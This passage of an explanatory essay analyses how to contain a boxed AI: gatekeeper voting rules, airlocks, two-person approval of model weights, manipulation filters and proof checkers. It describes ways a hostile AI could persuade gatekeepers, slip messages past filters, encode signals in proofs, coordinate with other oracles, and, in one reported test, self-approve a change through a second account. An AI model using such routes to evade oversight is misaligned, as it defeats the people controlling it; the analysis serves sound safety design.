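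A majority rule is worse than a single gatekeeper if each person is more likely than not to yield. If each of five gatekeepers independently has a 60 per cent chance of yielding, at least three will agree to release the AI 68 per cent of the time. Operators who fear a strong persuader should therefore require everyone's agreement, or nearly everyone's, and accept that one stubborn or absent gatekeeper can block a safe release.

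### An argument that works on everyone

All these figures assume that the gatekeepers yield independently. A common weakness is an argument or appeal that works on all of them at once. If the AI finds one with probability q, and otherwise has to win them over separately, the chance that all n agree is

q + (1 − q) × p^n.

The risk never falls below q, however many gatekeepers are added. With p at 60 per cent and q at 5 per cent, the risk is 12.4 per cent with five gatekeepers, 5.6 per cent with ten and 5.0 per cent with twenty. Going from five to ten removes more than half of the risk, but going from ten to twenty hardly changes it.

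Gatekeepers are likely to have a lot in common. They may have the same employer and training, and in an epidemic they may all have sick relatives to worry about. A disaster that the AI had predicted correctly would impress them all. Choosing gatekeepers with different professions and loyalties should lower q, and so should keeping some of them away from the conversation with the AI. But q also depends on the AI, because a better persuader will find common weaknesses that a worse one misses.

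Testing gatekeepers one at a time can't show how strongly their failures are connected. Suppose each of five gatekeepers yields in 62 per cent of trials. All five will yield in about 9 per cent of trials if their failures are independent, but in 62 per cent if a common weakness explains every failure. Operators could tell these cases apart by exposing two gatekeepers separately to the same AI and counting how often both yield. The expected rate is about 38 per cent in the first case and 62 per cent in the second.

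Such trials are dangerous if the gatekeepers can really release the AI. Participants in the LessWrong discussion therefore suggested a large red button that does nothing, or that switches the AI off at once so that it can't fall back on another plan. The operators would then reset the AI and treat the gatekeeper who had pressed the button as still under its influence. They could start with a weak AI and train people against each kind of appeal it discovered. The participant who proposed this expected an AI to eventually become clever enough to find an appeal that no training could counter. Trials with weaker systems would therefore be poor evidence of q for the system that matters most.

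### Removing the persuaded, and waiting

The value of removing gatekeepers who show signs of being persuaded depends heavily on whether supervisors replace them. Suppose all five gatekeepers must agree to a release, the AI wins over each with probability 99 per cent, and supervisors notice half of the converts before the vote. If supervisors fill each empty seat with a newcomer, the AI can work on the newcomer too. Each seat then ends up with an undetected convert 98 per cent of the time, and the chance of release is still about 90 per cent. If they leave the seat empty and count it as a refusal, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Finding one convert should therefore end that attempt at release.

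Supervisors also have to recognise persuasion. A gatekeeper who has come to believe that the AI deserves its freedom may keep quiet about it until the vote. Or the AI might convince the others that its firmest opponent is acting strangely, so that the rule removes that person. Honest AI agents also accused each other in the chess experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues.

A compulsory delay can also reduce the risk. If half of those persuaded change their minds during a week without contact with the AI, and all five gatekeepers must then vote again, the chance of release is 3 per cent even against the 99 per cent persuader. Against such a persuader, a week's wait reduces the risk far more than adding a few gatekeepers. There is very little evidence that persuasion wears off like this, apart from the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's first win, who later described his decision as a phase. A strong persuader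 would aim for conviction that lasts, or present an emergency that can't wait a week.

### Taking turns, and the airlock

Rotation is meant to stop any gatekeeper from spending too long with the AI. But if everyone on the rota can open the box, rotation increases the risk of release, because the AI needs to persuade only one of them and has a new person to try each shift. If five people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

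Shorter shifts might compensate for this. If five people share the hours that one person would have worked, and risk is proportional to time, each carries a risk of 2 per cent and the total is 9.6 per cent, almost the same as before. If persuasion instead depends on long acquaintance, each person's risk might fall to 0.5 per cent and the total to 2.5 per cent. The AI-box games give the second possibility a little support, since several gatekeepers held out for hours before they gave in. It is much safer to rotate the people who talk to the AI and give them no power to release it.

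A LessWrong proposal for an "airlock" separates the two jobs completely. It compares the box to a system of government, where executives act alone when speed matters, while legislatures and courts debate before settling anything important. It treats releasing an AI as the second kind of decision.

In the airlock, one person talks to the AI but can't release it. That person then makes a brief statement to a committee whose members have never spoken to the AI. If they agree unanimously that the statement concerns only the permitted task, one of them passes it to the outside world. The only permitted task is getting help to build a more trustworthy AI, so a friendly system has a reason to co-operate, and a hostile one should be able to do little except stall.

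The talker and the committee would also take a drug that prevents them from forming long-term memories, so that nobody could go home and act on the AI's suggestions. This would deal with a problem in the sealed room proposed by Cohen and colleagues, where the operator might leave still convinced that the AI deserved its freedom. The airlock's designer had trouble finding a suitable drug. Alcohol is fairly effective, but it would also make the talker easier to manipulate.

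The design's main strength is that the AI can't see the committee or answer its objections. Suppose the talker is certain to give in, but a short second-hand plea would persuade each of five committee members only one time in ten. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them agree is one in 100,000. The author thinks even one in ten is pessimistic, arguing that if anyone could talk a stranger into this within a minute, people would have discovered how by now. This is a reasonable argument about human persuaders, but it is weak evidence about an AI far more persuasive than they are, which could dictate the statement word for word to a talker who trusts it.

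A theory of how to build trustworthy AI would also presumably fill many pages, so a committee that accepts only a brief statement won't get one. If it accepts the pages, the AI has a long channel again. The committee checks whether the statement stays on the subject, and a theory with a deliberate flaw would pass. The author suggests comparing the work of several different AIs, which might not all choose the same flaw. The author also expects competition between developers to weaken the safeguards because the method is so slow.

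### What happened when two officials had to agree

Experiments on bribery give some evidence about how colleagues influence each other. Many organisations try to prevent corruption with the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to handle any sensitive decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle on 192 people in Munich.

One player acted as a firm and could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe or keep it. An official who kept it could then do the firm a corrupt favour or do nothing. The favour earned the firm 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds.

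Some participants played the official alone, while others shared the role in pairs. Members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. If they reached no agreement after that, the honest option took effect, so either member could block a corrupt deal.

Single officials completed corrupt deals 25 per cent of the time. Pairs did so 47 per cent of the time when each member received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they split it. If the members of a pair had yielded independently at the single officials' rate, pairs would have completed corrupt deals about 6 per cent of the time.

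Much of the corruption arose in the rounds after the first vote. Pairs with full bribes disagreed at first in 32 per cent of deals, and 73 per cent of those disagreements ended in corruption, even though one member had wanted to refuse and could have done so. Pairs who split the bribe disagreed at first in 39 per cent of deals, and 53 per cent of those disagreements ended that way. If the first votes had been final, about 24 per cent of deals with full bribes and 22 per cent with split bribes would have been corrupt, almost the same as with one official.

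The messages help explain this. Schikora classified 132 statements and found that 56 per cent argued for whatever would bring in more bribes over time, while only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. When somebody raised that harm, the conversation usually moved to an argument for taking the money.

The two members' first votes were also slightly correlated. With full bribes, each member chose corruption at the first vote about 40 per cent of the time. If they had chosen independently, both would have chosen corruption in 16 per cent of deals, but both did so in 24 per cent, because they saw the same bribe and a large one tempted both. Pairs tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones more than single officials did, which taught the firm to pay more. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 8 units has a 56 per cent chance of leading to a corrupt deal with one official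 and a 72 per cent chance with a pair on full bribes.

The players had good reason to be corrupt, since they were anonymous, they faced no punishment, and the game paid both officials for giving in. Gatekeepers normally gain nothing from a release and have much to fear from it. An AI can give them a reason to agree by promising something they all want, and the experiment suggests that discussing the offer might then make them more likely to accept. At the least, it shows that the p^n formula can fail badly when people see each other's votes.

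It also suggests a simple improvement. Gatekeepers could discuss the AI's answers as much as they like but vote on release only once, in secret and without giving reasons. Members who voted against release would then never have to defend their decision to colleagues. This would need testing, because Schikora's players might have voted differently had they known that the first vote was final.

Other evidence on the four-eyes principle is more favourable. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the principle to the people offering bribes. Requiring two bribers instead of one made no difference when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when it was repeated. Groups can evidently restrain or embolden their members, depending on what the members stand to gain.

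There is little direct evidence about AI and groups. The trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues shows that discussion isn't a sufficient defence, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have done worse alone.

### Two-person approval at AI companies

AI companies already use small k-of-n rules to protect their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model outside the company's controls, so copying them out is a form of release.

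Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a general version in *Frontier Model Security* in 2023. Nobody would have permanent access to critical infrastructure. Employees would have to ask a coworker for access, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures explains how this works for model weights. An employee must identify themselves with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorisation on the spot. The permission then expires automatically. The company's February 2026 risk report applies the rule to "model weights and other sensitive resources".

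Other developers describe similar controls in less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, had a security level called "Lockdown of unilateral access". The company's April 2026 revision raised its standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the change.

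These companies designed the rules mainly to stop thieves, and a gatekeeper persuaded by an AI is a different threat. Anthropic's 2025 report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its standard is meant to stop, and defines them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These are the people an AI would need to persuade. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later assessment, notes that two-party approval was still in place that summer and that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet stop them.

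The strength of a two-person rule also depends on who may be the second person. Suppose the AI has persuaded one employee, who may ask any of 20 colleagues for approval. If each colleague would agree one time in ten, the chance that at least one of them agrees is 88 per cent. If the rule names the second person in advance, that chance falls to 10 per cent. A log that shows each person asked all the earlier refusals would also help.

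The system must also check that the second approver is a different person. In a July 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent used a second account it controlled to approve a change it had proposed.

### When the group also approves the answers

Requiring several people to approve release does not stop the AI from steering people through its answers. To prevent that, the group would also have to approve each answer before anyone acts on it, which Turchin's ban on private discussion with the AI roughly implies.

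Frequent approval soon becomes routine. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests from its AI agents, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Many of those approvals were no doubt correct. But five reviewers who each approved 93 per cent of answers without reading them would together let through about 70 per cent of all answers, good or bad. People can give their full attention to a release decision that might come up once in a project's lifetime, but an oracle in daily use would produce thousands of answers for them to review.

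Even attentive reviewers will miss steering if each answer is good on its own terms. For example, the AI that knows five effective drugs may recommend the one whose factory suits its plans. Every committee member checks whether the drug works, finds that it does, and approves it. In the formula, q is close to 1 because the answer correctly passes the test they all apply. Adding more reviewers would change nothing unless they asked a different question, such as who benefits from the factory. The committee could instead ask for every drug that works and choose one at random. The AI would then no longer control the final choice, though it could still leave drugs off the list.

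## Programs that screen answers before people read them

An output filter is a program that inspects, changes or blocks a boxed AI's answers before people see them. It applies the same checks to every answer, whereas a committee that has approved hundreds of good answers will soon start skimming. The filter might block a plea for release, or detect that the AI keeps recommending drugs that need the same kind of factory.

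A filter could notice the factories only if it understood a good deal about drugs, industry and what the oracle might want. The central difficulty is that a program too simple to be persuaded can't judge what an answer means, and the AI may be able to mislead a program that understands the answer.

### Programs with nothing to persuade

Yampolskiy's protocol uses simple, unintelligent programs for all supervision, maintenance and communication with the AI, and none of them has any means of releasing it. Such a program could enforce a list of permitted answers, for example by passing on any whole number from 0 to 999 and discarding everything else. Engineers could read every line of its code, and it would reject even a very moving plea as an invalid entry.

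Simple programs can also alter answers. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to an output to destroy hidden messages, which an AI could place in the fine detail of an image. They also mention shuffling the answers to a few yes/no questions so that their order can't carry a message.

An AI can get around a screening program even though it can't persuade it. A filter that blocks the words "let me out" will pass a request to plug in the maintenance cable. If the AI answers with numbers that identify drugs, a filter that accepts any number up to 999 will accept the number of the wrong drug. Simple rules are enough only when people have already judged every answer the rules allow.

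Babcock and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of tripwire, which are monitors that shut the AI down when something looks wrong. A technical tripwire detects events such as the AI modifying its own code, regardless of what the AI is thinking. A semantic tripwire looks for particular thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive the developers. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design the contents of semantic tripwires and advised researchers to work on technical ones. But a technical tripwire would not stop a persuasive message, because it doesn't check what the message says.

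### Programs that read for meaning

Turchin proposes an "output gatekeeper", a narrow AI that would check the main AI's answers for known kinds of failure and calculate the consequences of acting on them. He also proposes a gatekeeper for incoming questions, with reasoning so simple that its own safety would not be a concern. The output gatekeeper seems unlikely to be that simple, because a program that can work out the consequences of, for example, building a new kind of drug factory is already a fairly capable AI.

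Turchin proposes a program that would monitor the operators for changes in emotion, drowsiness, suspicious keywords and attempts to reach forbidden data. It would never read the AI's answers, so the AI could influence it only through the people it watches. But the program may miss a gatekeeper who has calmly accepted a bad argument, and it will probably flag one who is excited after reading a real cure for cancer.

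Asking operators whether they feel manipulated would probably not help much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them or favouring one hotel over a better one. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten.

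A separate program also checked the conversations for manipulation. When it found some, one group of 30 people saw a cartoon dog bark and a warning they could dismiss. This group followed the chatbot's steering 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for people without help. Another group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. They followed the steering 63 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for people without help. A filter that analyses meaning can therefore protect people who don't notice manipulation, at least against an ordinary chatbot.

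### How often the classifiers are wrong

The program behind the barking dog is a classifier, which sorts text into categories. The researchers tried nine freely available language models and chose the one that matched their script most often, on 92 per cent of 90 test replies. In the experiment itself, agreement fell to about 80 per cent. On average, the classifier missed 1.3 of the ten manipulative replies and raised false alarms on 4.4 of the 18 harmless ones, so about a third of its alarms were false. The chatbot didn't follow the script perfectly either. Human coders found manipulation in 88 per cent of the replies that were supposed to contain it and in 2 per cent of the others.

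An oracle with a long-term plan would presumably manipulate people much less often. If one answer in 100 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 answers would produce about 9 correct alarms and 243 false ones. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false alarms.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had less success. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, they wanted to label a chatbot's manipulative tactics while people talked to it. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so they abandoned it.

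The researchers told the chatbot to plan a tactic before writing each reply, and took the labels from these plans. Among 488 participants, warnings based on the plans reduced the shift in belief towards the chatbot's hidden aim by 78 per cent. However, the warning system had access to the chatbot's actual intentions, and a boxed AI with something to hide is unlikely to provide an honest plan.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a language model that looked for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. It was right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time. Inconsistent human ratings may partly explain this, because experts who looked at a small sample agreed with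 laypeople no more often than chance would predict. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to judge a classifier's accuracy.

Simple programs do better when facts can settle the matter. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a rule-based program sorted sales claims into accurate, misleading and false, and matched hand-made labels in all 30 test cases. With only 30 cases, the true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Another rule-based program was meant to measure which way a committee's discussion was leaning. It matched hand-made labels only 76.9 per cent of the time, and the researchers dropped it because they had required at least 85 per cent.

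Even a perfect detector of manipulative cues might not stop persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people. They told the AI in some conversations to use manipulative cues and in others only to pursue a hidden goal. In simulated conversations about public policy, 64.5 per cent of its replies contained a cue when it was told to use them, and 22.3 per cent did when it was told only to pursue the goal. Yet among real participants who began on the other side of a policy question, about 49 per cent switched when the AI was told to use cues and 46 per cent when it was not. Among people who read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the AI, 31 per cent switched.

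Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. This is only a correlation, but a filter that removes clumsy emotional appeals might make the AI more persuasive.

### Text written to pass the filter

Almost all of these error rates come from text whose authors weren't trying to deceive a classifier. The datasets used to train classifiers have the same limitation. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) describes three of them: 4,000 examples from film dialogue, 1,038 from courtrooms and 5,000 from web videos. According to *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), earlier work with the film dialogues only classified two-person conversations as manipulative or not. Screenwriters usually want the audience to spot a manipulator, while a boxed AI would want its manipulation to go unnoticed.

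An error rate is also an average over many messages, and an adversary can choose which messages to send. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of manipulative texts. An AI that writes 1,000 of them and can predict the filter's verdicts will find about ten that pass. It needs to send only one of those, so the filter never stops it. Experiments with other kinds of monitor have also found that a model trained against one can learn to hide the monitored behaviour instead of giving it up.

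Secrecy makes the filter harder for the AI to evade. Babcock and colleagues want to keep tripwires out of memory that the AI can read, and resetting the AI after each answer would stop it from learning which messages the filter had blocked. But an AI that knows nothing about the filter can still keep trying. If each manipulative answer has a 13 per cent chance of slipping through, as in *AI Watchdog*, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 94 per cent.

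If the operators shut the project down at the first alarm, that classifier's rate of false alarms would leave an honest oracle with less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 20 harmless answers. A stricter filter would lower that chance further, and a more lenient one would let more of a dishonest oracle's harmful answers through.

Several filters in a row are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Turchin calculates that if each of 30 safety measures fails 90 per cent of the time, all will fail together only 4.2 per cent of the time. As with gatekeepers, this figure holds only if the failures are independent, but classifiers trained on the same film scripts are likely to miss the same messages.

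Someone has to read the blocked answers to find out whether the filter works and to check for false alarms, but these are the messages that the filter rated most dangerous. Turchin points out that an AI could plan to be stopped and then escape through the people who study its logs. Babcock and colleagues suggest that detection systems may need to censor the details of what happened.

### Rewriting the answers

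A filter can avoid some decisions about which answers to block by rewriting every answer. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes a second AI that paraphrases each message before an employee reads it, keeping the meaning and removing the rhetoric. A weaker model that people already trust could do this. For example, if the boxed AI wrote an emotional letter about the 300 children who will die every hour it stays confined, the employee would read "The system requests release and estimates that 300 people will die for every hour of delay."

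Paraphrasing an answer can remove its emotional appeal, but the claim remains and may be enough to persuade the reader. For this reason, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that paraphrasing will work best against persuasion that depends on presentation, and will do very little against lies, offers of reward or rational arguments, which work through the message's content. Akbulut and colleagues mention large experiments in which an AI's persuasive power came mainly from the facts in its replies, which a faithful paraphrase would keep.

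Rewriting a text doesn't automatically make it less persuasive. For the benchmark in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), researchers asked language models to paraphrase persuasive passages while keeping the same level of persuasion. A program that rewrites answers to protect readers needs instructions to make them less persuasive, and its developers would have to test whether the rewritten answers change readers' minds less than the originals do.

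A summary removes more than a paraphrase does. Reducing ten pages to three sentences leaves little room for a hidden plan and makes the message short enough for people to check each claim. But a summary of a machine design, a computer program or a chemical recipe loses most of the original's value, because the exact details matter. In those cases, the AI could honestly tell its operators that the summary is useless and that they should read the original.

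The weaker model has to read the original answer too, which makes it the first target of any persuasion. It can't simplify an argument it doesn't understand, so it may copy the dangerous part word for word. Language models also sometimes obey instructions in text they are supposed to process, and the boxed AI could use its answer to tell the weaker model what to write. The employee would then trust the result more than the original, because it appeared to come from the safe model.

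### Comparing several oracles

To check an oracle without judging its answer, operators can put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate and stop the project if the answers differ. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave an argument for this method that holds even if every oracle is inclined to lie.

The design relies on an idea from game theory. If two friends lose each other in a railway station and neither has a phone, both may go to the big clock because each expects the other to think of it. Lying oracles face a similar problem, since they must all give the same answer without discussing it. A question usually has many false answers but only one true one, so the truth is the easiest answer to agree on. An oracle that tells a lie of its own will probably give a different answer from the others.

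Suppose only one of ten possible cures works, and two hostile oracles each name one of the other nine at random. They will agree one time in nine, and three such oracles will all agree one time in 81. With a thousand false answers to choose from, two would agree only one time in a thousand. But a yes/no question has only one false answer, so two oracles that both lie will always agree. Comparing oracles therefore gives the least protection with one-bit answers, which are otherwise the safest kind.

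The calculation also assumes that no lie stands out. If everyone knows that the laboratory's director hopes the third cure will work, the third cure is another natural meeting point. An obviously pleasing answer, such as "yes" to "Are you safe?", may attract the liars even more than the truth does, because people are less likely to question it.

Comparing similar oracles is also a good way to catch unstable reasoning. Turchin suggests running copies of the same AI with slightly different goals or starting conditions, and switching both off if they reach radically different conclusions. This works poorly for catching lies, since a copy can guess what the other will say by asking itself the same question. Oracles from rival developers with different training would find it harder to co-ordinate their answers, though they may still have learned the same mistakes from shared training texts.

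Stopping the whole project after one disagreement is a harsh rule. If two honest oracles are each right 99 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent and never match, they have only a 13 per cent chance of agreeing on 100 questions in a row. Operators would soon be tempted to discard the disputed answer and carry on.

Discarding every answer on which two oracles disagree would give a single liar a veto. Suppose an honest oracle and a hostile one assess five drugs, all of which work. The hostile oracle tells the truth about the drug whose factory would serve its aims and lies about the other four. The operators discard the four disputed answers and correctly conclude that the fifth drug works, but the liar has chosen which drug they learn about. An oracle allowed to answer "undetermined" can steer research in the same way. A majority vote among three oracles would remove a lone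 liar's veto, as long as the other two are honest and competent.

When the answers are numbers, a very simple program can compare them without understanding what they mean. Turchin's output gatekeeper would average the answers, but a single dishonest oracle can shift an average by any amount. If two honest oracles forecast 10 and 12 and a third outputs 100, the average is about 41. The median is 12, and it stays between 10 and 12 whatever the third oracle outputs.

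Checking whether two oracles give identical answers doesn't work for essays. Two honest oracles will write different research plans, so a program that understands research plans, or a person who reads both, has to decide whether the plans agree in substance.

### Are dumber safeguards safer?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom held that dumber safeguards are safer. An AI can't persuade a program that has no opinions, and people can work out in advance everything that a short program will do. Complicated software is much harder to trust. Babcock and colleagues found that every major product for isolating programs from the rest of a computer had had a critical security flaw within the previous two years.

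But a dumb filter leaves the difficult judgements to the gatekeepers. If the program that accepts numbers up to 999 accepted essays of up to 999 words instead, it would still be immune to persuasion, but the gatekeepers would have to read and judge the essay. The principle is sound for safeguards that enforce a limit people have already chosen, such as a length, a format or a delay. It is little help in judging an answer that fits within those limits.

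A cleverer filter can still be a useful addition if it can only block answers. An AI that misleads it can get through an answer that people would have seen without the filter, or use it to suppress selected truths. A model that rewrites answers has more power, because an AI that controls it can show the gatekeepers any words it likes. The simple limits should therefore come after the clever program, so that they apply to whatever it produces.

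Even a filter that can only block answers may do harm if people rely on it too much. Turchin compares elaborate containment to a helmet that leads motorcyclists to ride faster, and expects people who have such containment to attempt more dangerous experiments. A laboratory whose classifier catches most manipulation by today's chatbots might trust it enough to let a much stronger oracle write at length.

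The trade-off between simplicity and understanding is least severe when a simple program can verify that an answer is correct. A proof checker can do this for questions that people can state in formal logic.

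## Answers accepted only with a machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a small program that mechanically verifies each step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it. If the checker controls the boxed AI's only channel, it will reject a plea for release, no matter how persuasive, because the plea is not a valid proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling advanced AI with mathematics, points out that no system can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. Checking a proof also takes little computation, even if finding it was extremely hard.

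### What the checker checks

Consider the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. Somebody first has to define an even number, as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. A proof could then run as follows:

1. a = 2 × k, because a is even.
2. b = 2 × m, because b is even.
3. a + b = 2 × k + 2 × m, from lines 1 and 2.
4. a + b = 2 × (k + m), from line 3 by the distributive law.
5. a + b is even, from line 4 and the definition.

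The checker compares each line with a fixed list of rules. If line 4 ended in 2 × (k × m), no rule would produce it, and the checker would reject the proof. It would also reject the proof if the justification given for line 4 were the opinion of every great mathematician.

People still have to trust the statement they wrote. Someone who wants a list-sorting program might ask for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that discards the list and returns an empty one meets that requirement, and the proof would be valid. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A hostile AI would look for such gaps, though an honest one might also exploit them by accident.

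Anyone who accepts an AI's answers only with a machine-checked proof has to trust the proof checker. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a proof-only design in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), and some readers doubted that any software could be free of bugs. A commenter, jsteinhardt, first put the chance of an error-free checker at about 99.9 per cent, assuming one error per million lines of code. After seeing better evidence, jsteinhardt revised the rate for very good code to about one error per 10,000 lines, which gives a 1,000-line checker roughly a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one. Many errors would only make the checker reject valid proofs, but a hostile AI needs just one that lets a false proof through. Running the proof through several checkers written by different programmers reduces this risk.

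Another commenter argued that a secure checker is impossible because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Others replied that this confuses checking a proof with finding one. A program that searches for a proof may search forever, whereas a checker goes through the lines it is given and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow.

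### A verdict, or a proof to read

Christiano imagined a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy humanity but cares even more about its own survival. Its owner can destroy it or send it to another world, from which it can't affect people. In a less fanciful version, an AI wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. They press the reward button if it delivers a valid proof and the punishment button if it doesn't.

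Christiano rejected letting people read every valid proof, because a valid proof might also contain an encoded threat. One theorem has many proofs, and the AI could encode a message in its choice among them. If a proof uses 20 smaller results that can come in any order, there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 61 bits. At five bits a letter, that is enough for a 12-letter message, and the choice of variable names could carry more. A program could sort the smaller results and rename the variables in a standard way, but the AI would still choose between different lines of argument.

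A long proof can also contain things its publishers miss. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication included the solution to another famous problem, about how much computation it takes to decide whether every item in a list is different. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed, and two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication.

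Christiano's second filter shows people only whether the AI found a valid proof, and always does so after exactly ten minutes so that the timing reveals nothing. This single bit is safer than a low-bandwidth oracle's "yes", which may be a lie, because only a valid proof triggers a "yes" here. People can therefore rely on a "yes" even from an AI that hates them. But the AI can cause a misleading "no" by withholding a proof, so people learn very little from a "no" unless they know the AI was trying. Withholding proofs also lets the AI steer what mathematicians work on next, much as an oracle can by answering "undetermined".

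*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes an extreme version of the design. People choose the theorems beforehand, the AI tries to prove them from the standard axioms of set theory, and a verifier outputs a 0 or a 1 before thermite destroys it. The sceptical character agrees that this "might actually work" but calls it "useless". Most of the work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is finding the right theorem to prove, so the box would have advanced MIRI's field by perhaps a month. If the AI may also suggest theorems, it can again communicate much more than a 0 or a 1.

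"Useless" is too harsh for other fields. Even according to the dialogue, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead. Engineers who have written an aircraft's control software already know they want to prove that it meets its specification, so a bare "yes" gives them what they need.

### Asking for the only possible answer

People often need the solution itself. Christiano thought they could extract it from verdicts alone by using a new AI for each question. The operators ask the first AI for a proof one binary digit long, the next for a proof two digits long, and so on until an AI succeeds.

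Suppose the first success comes at four digits, where the AIs can find three valid proofs: 0110, 0111 and 1011. (Real proofs are much longer.) The operators ask for one that begins with 0 and get a "yes". They get a "no" for 00, so the proof must begin with 01, and another "no" for 010, so it must begin with 011. A "yes" for 0110 completes it. This proof is the first in numerical order among the shortest ones the AIs could find, so no AI selected it.

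This takes about two questions per digit. Christiano also described a faster method, which works much like the random function in *How to safely use an optimizer*. The operators add random constraints, each ruling out about half the remaining proofs. If a million proofs exist, twenty constraints leave about one. The last AI then hands over the whole proof, but only one message can get through the filter. For a proof a trillion digits long, the operators would need about 80 questions instead of two trillion.

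As a shortcut, one reader suggested asking for a proof together with a second proof that no shorter one exists. But it is very hard to establish that a proof is the shortest. For a proof of only 100 binary digits, there are about 2^100 shorter candidates to rule out, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need 40 billion years. A clever argument might avoid the search, but Christiano doubted that anyone would find one. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, in a hundred years, but he did not expect them to be able to show that their proof was the shortest. Operators would have to settle for the shortest proof the AI reported finding.

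In the comments, Yudkowsky raised a more serious problem, which is that the AIs could co-operate without communicating, because each could predict what others in its position would do. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, added that they might all settle on the first proof that contains a harmful message. If that proof is 0111 in the example, the AI that could supply 0110 stays silent, so the operators conclude that the last digit is 1 and obtain the harmful proof.

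The silent AI gives up its reward. Christiano at first replied that it would never do this, because it cares most about its own fate and the other AIs can't repay it. The commenter jimrandomh accepted the reasoning but doubted its premise, because an AI might expect that taking over the world would let it undo the punishment. Wei Dai later suggested that the AIs might commit to co-operating before knowing which of them would have to make the sacrifice. Christiano changed his mind and added a note to his post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

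The bare verdict is still reliable despite this failure, because a valid proof establishes its theorem whatever the AI's goals. But people can no longer be sure that the AI did not influence which proof they read. Operators could avoid the problem by asking only questions with a single right answer, such as the prime factors of 91 in ascending order, where a program can reject anything except 7 and 13. Christiano's earlier post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) drew this distinction, warning that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing one. Most interesting theorems, however, have many proofs.

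That post was mainly about stopping an AI from leaking information around the filter, for example through its computer's radio emissions. Christiano proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The operators would decrypt the AI's output only if it had passed the check. *FHE can't save us* estimates that this method takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation, so an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years on the same machine.

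### From mathematical software to interactive proofs

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) applied the idea to software that scientists already used. Computer algebra systems solve equations and simplify formulas, so Sarma and Hay regarded them as primitive oracles for mathematics. But these systems usually give answers without proofs. A program that simplifies √(x²) to x, for instance, is wrong when x is negative. Sarma and Hay feared that a more capable AI could exploit such flaws to give people hard-to-verify answers that serve a hidden plan.

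One proposal was for developers to connect AI systems to theorem provers, which check every step of a proof. At the time, writing a proof for such a checker was often harder than writing the most rigorous proof on paper, and people mostly did it only for critical software and hardware. AI has since taken over much of this work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones was changing mathematics. If a boxed AI did this work, people would still need to write the statement to be proved themselves, because the AI could otherwise choose definitions that suited it.

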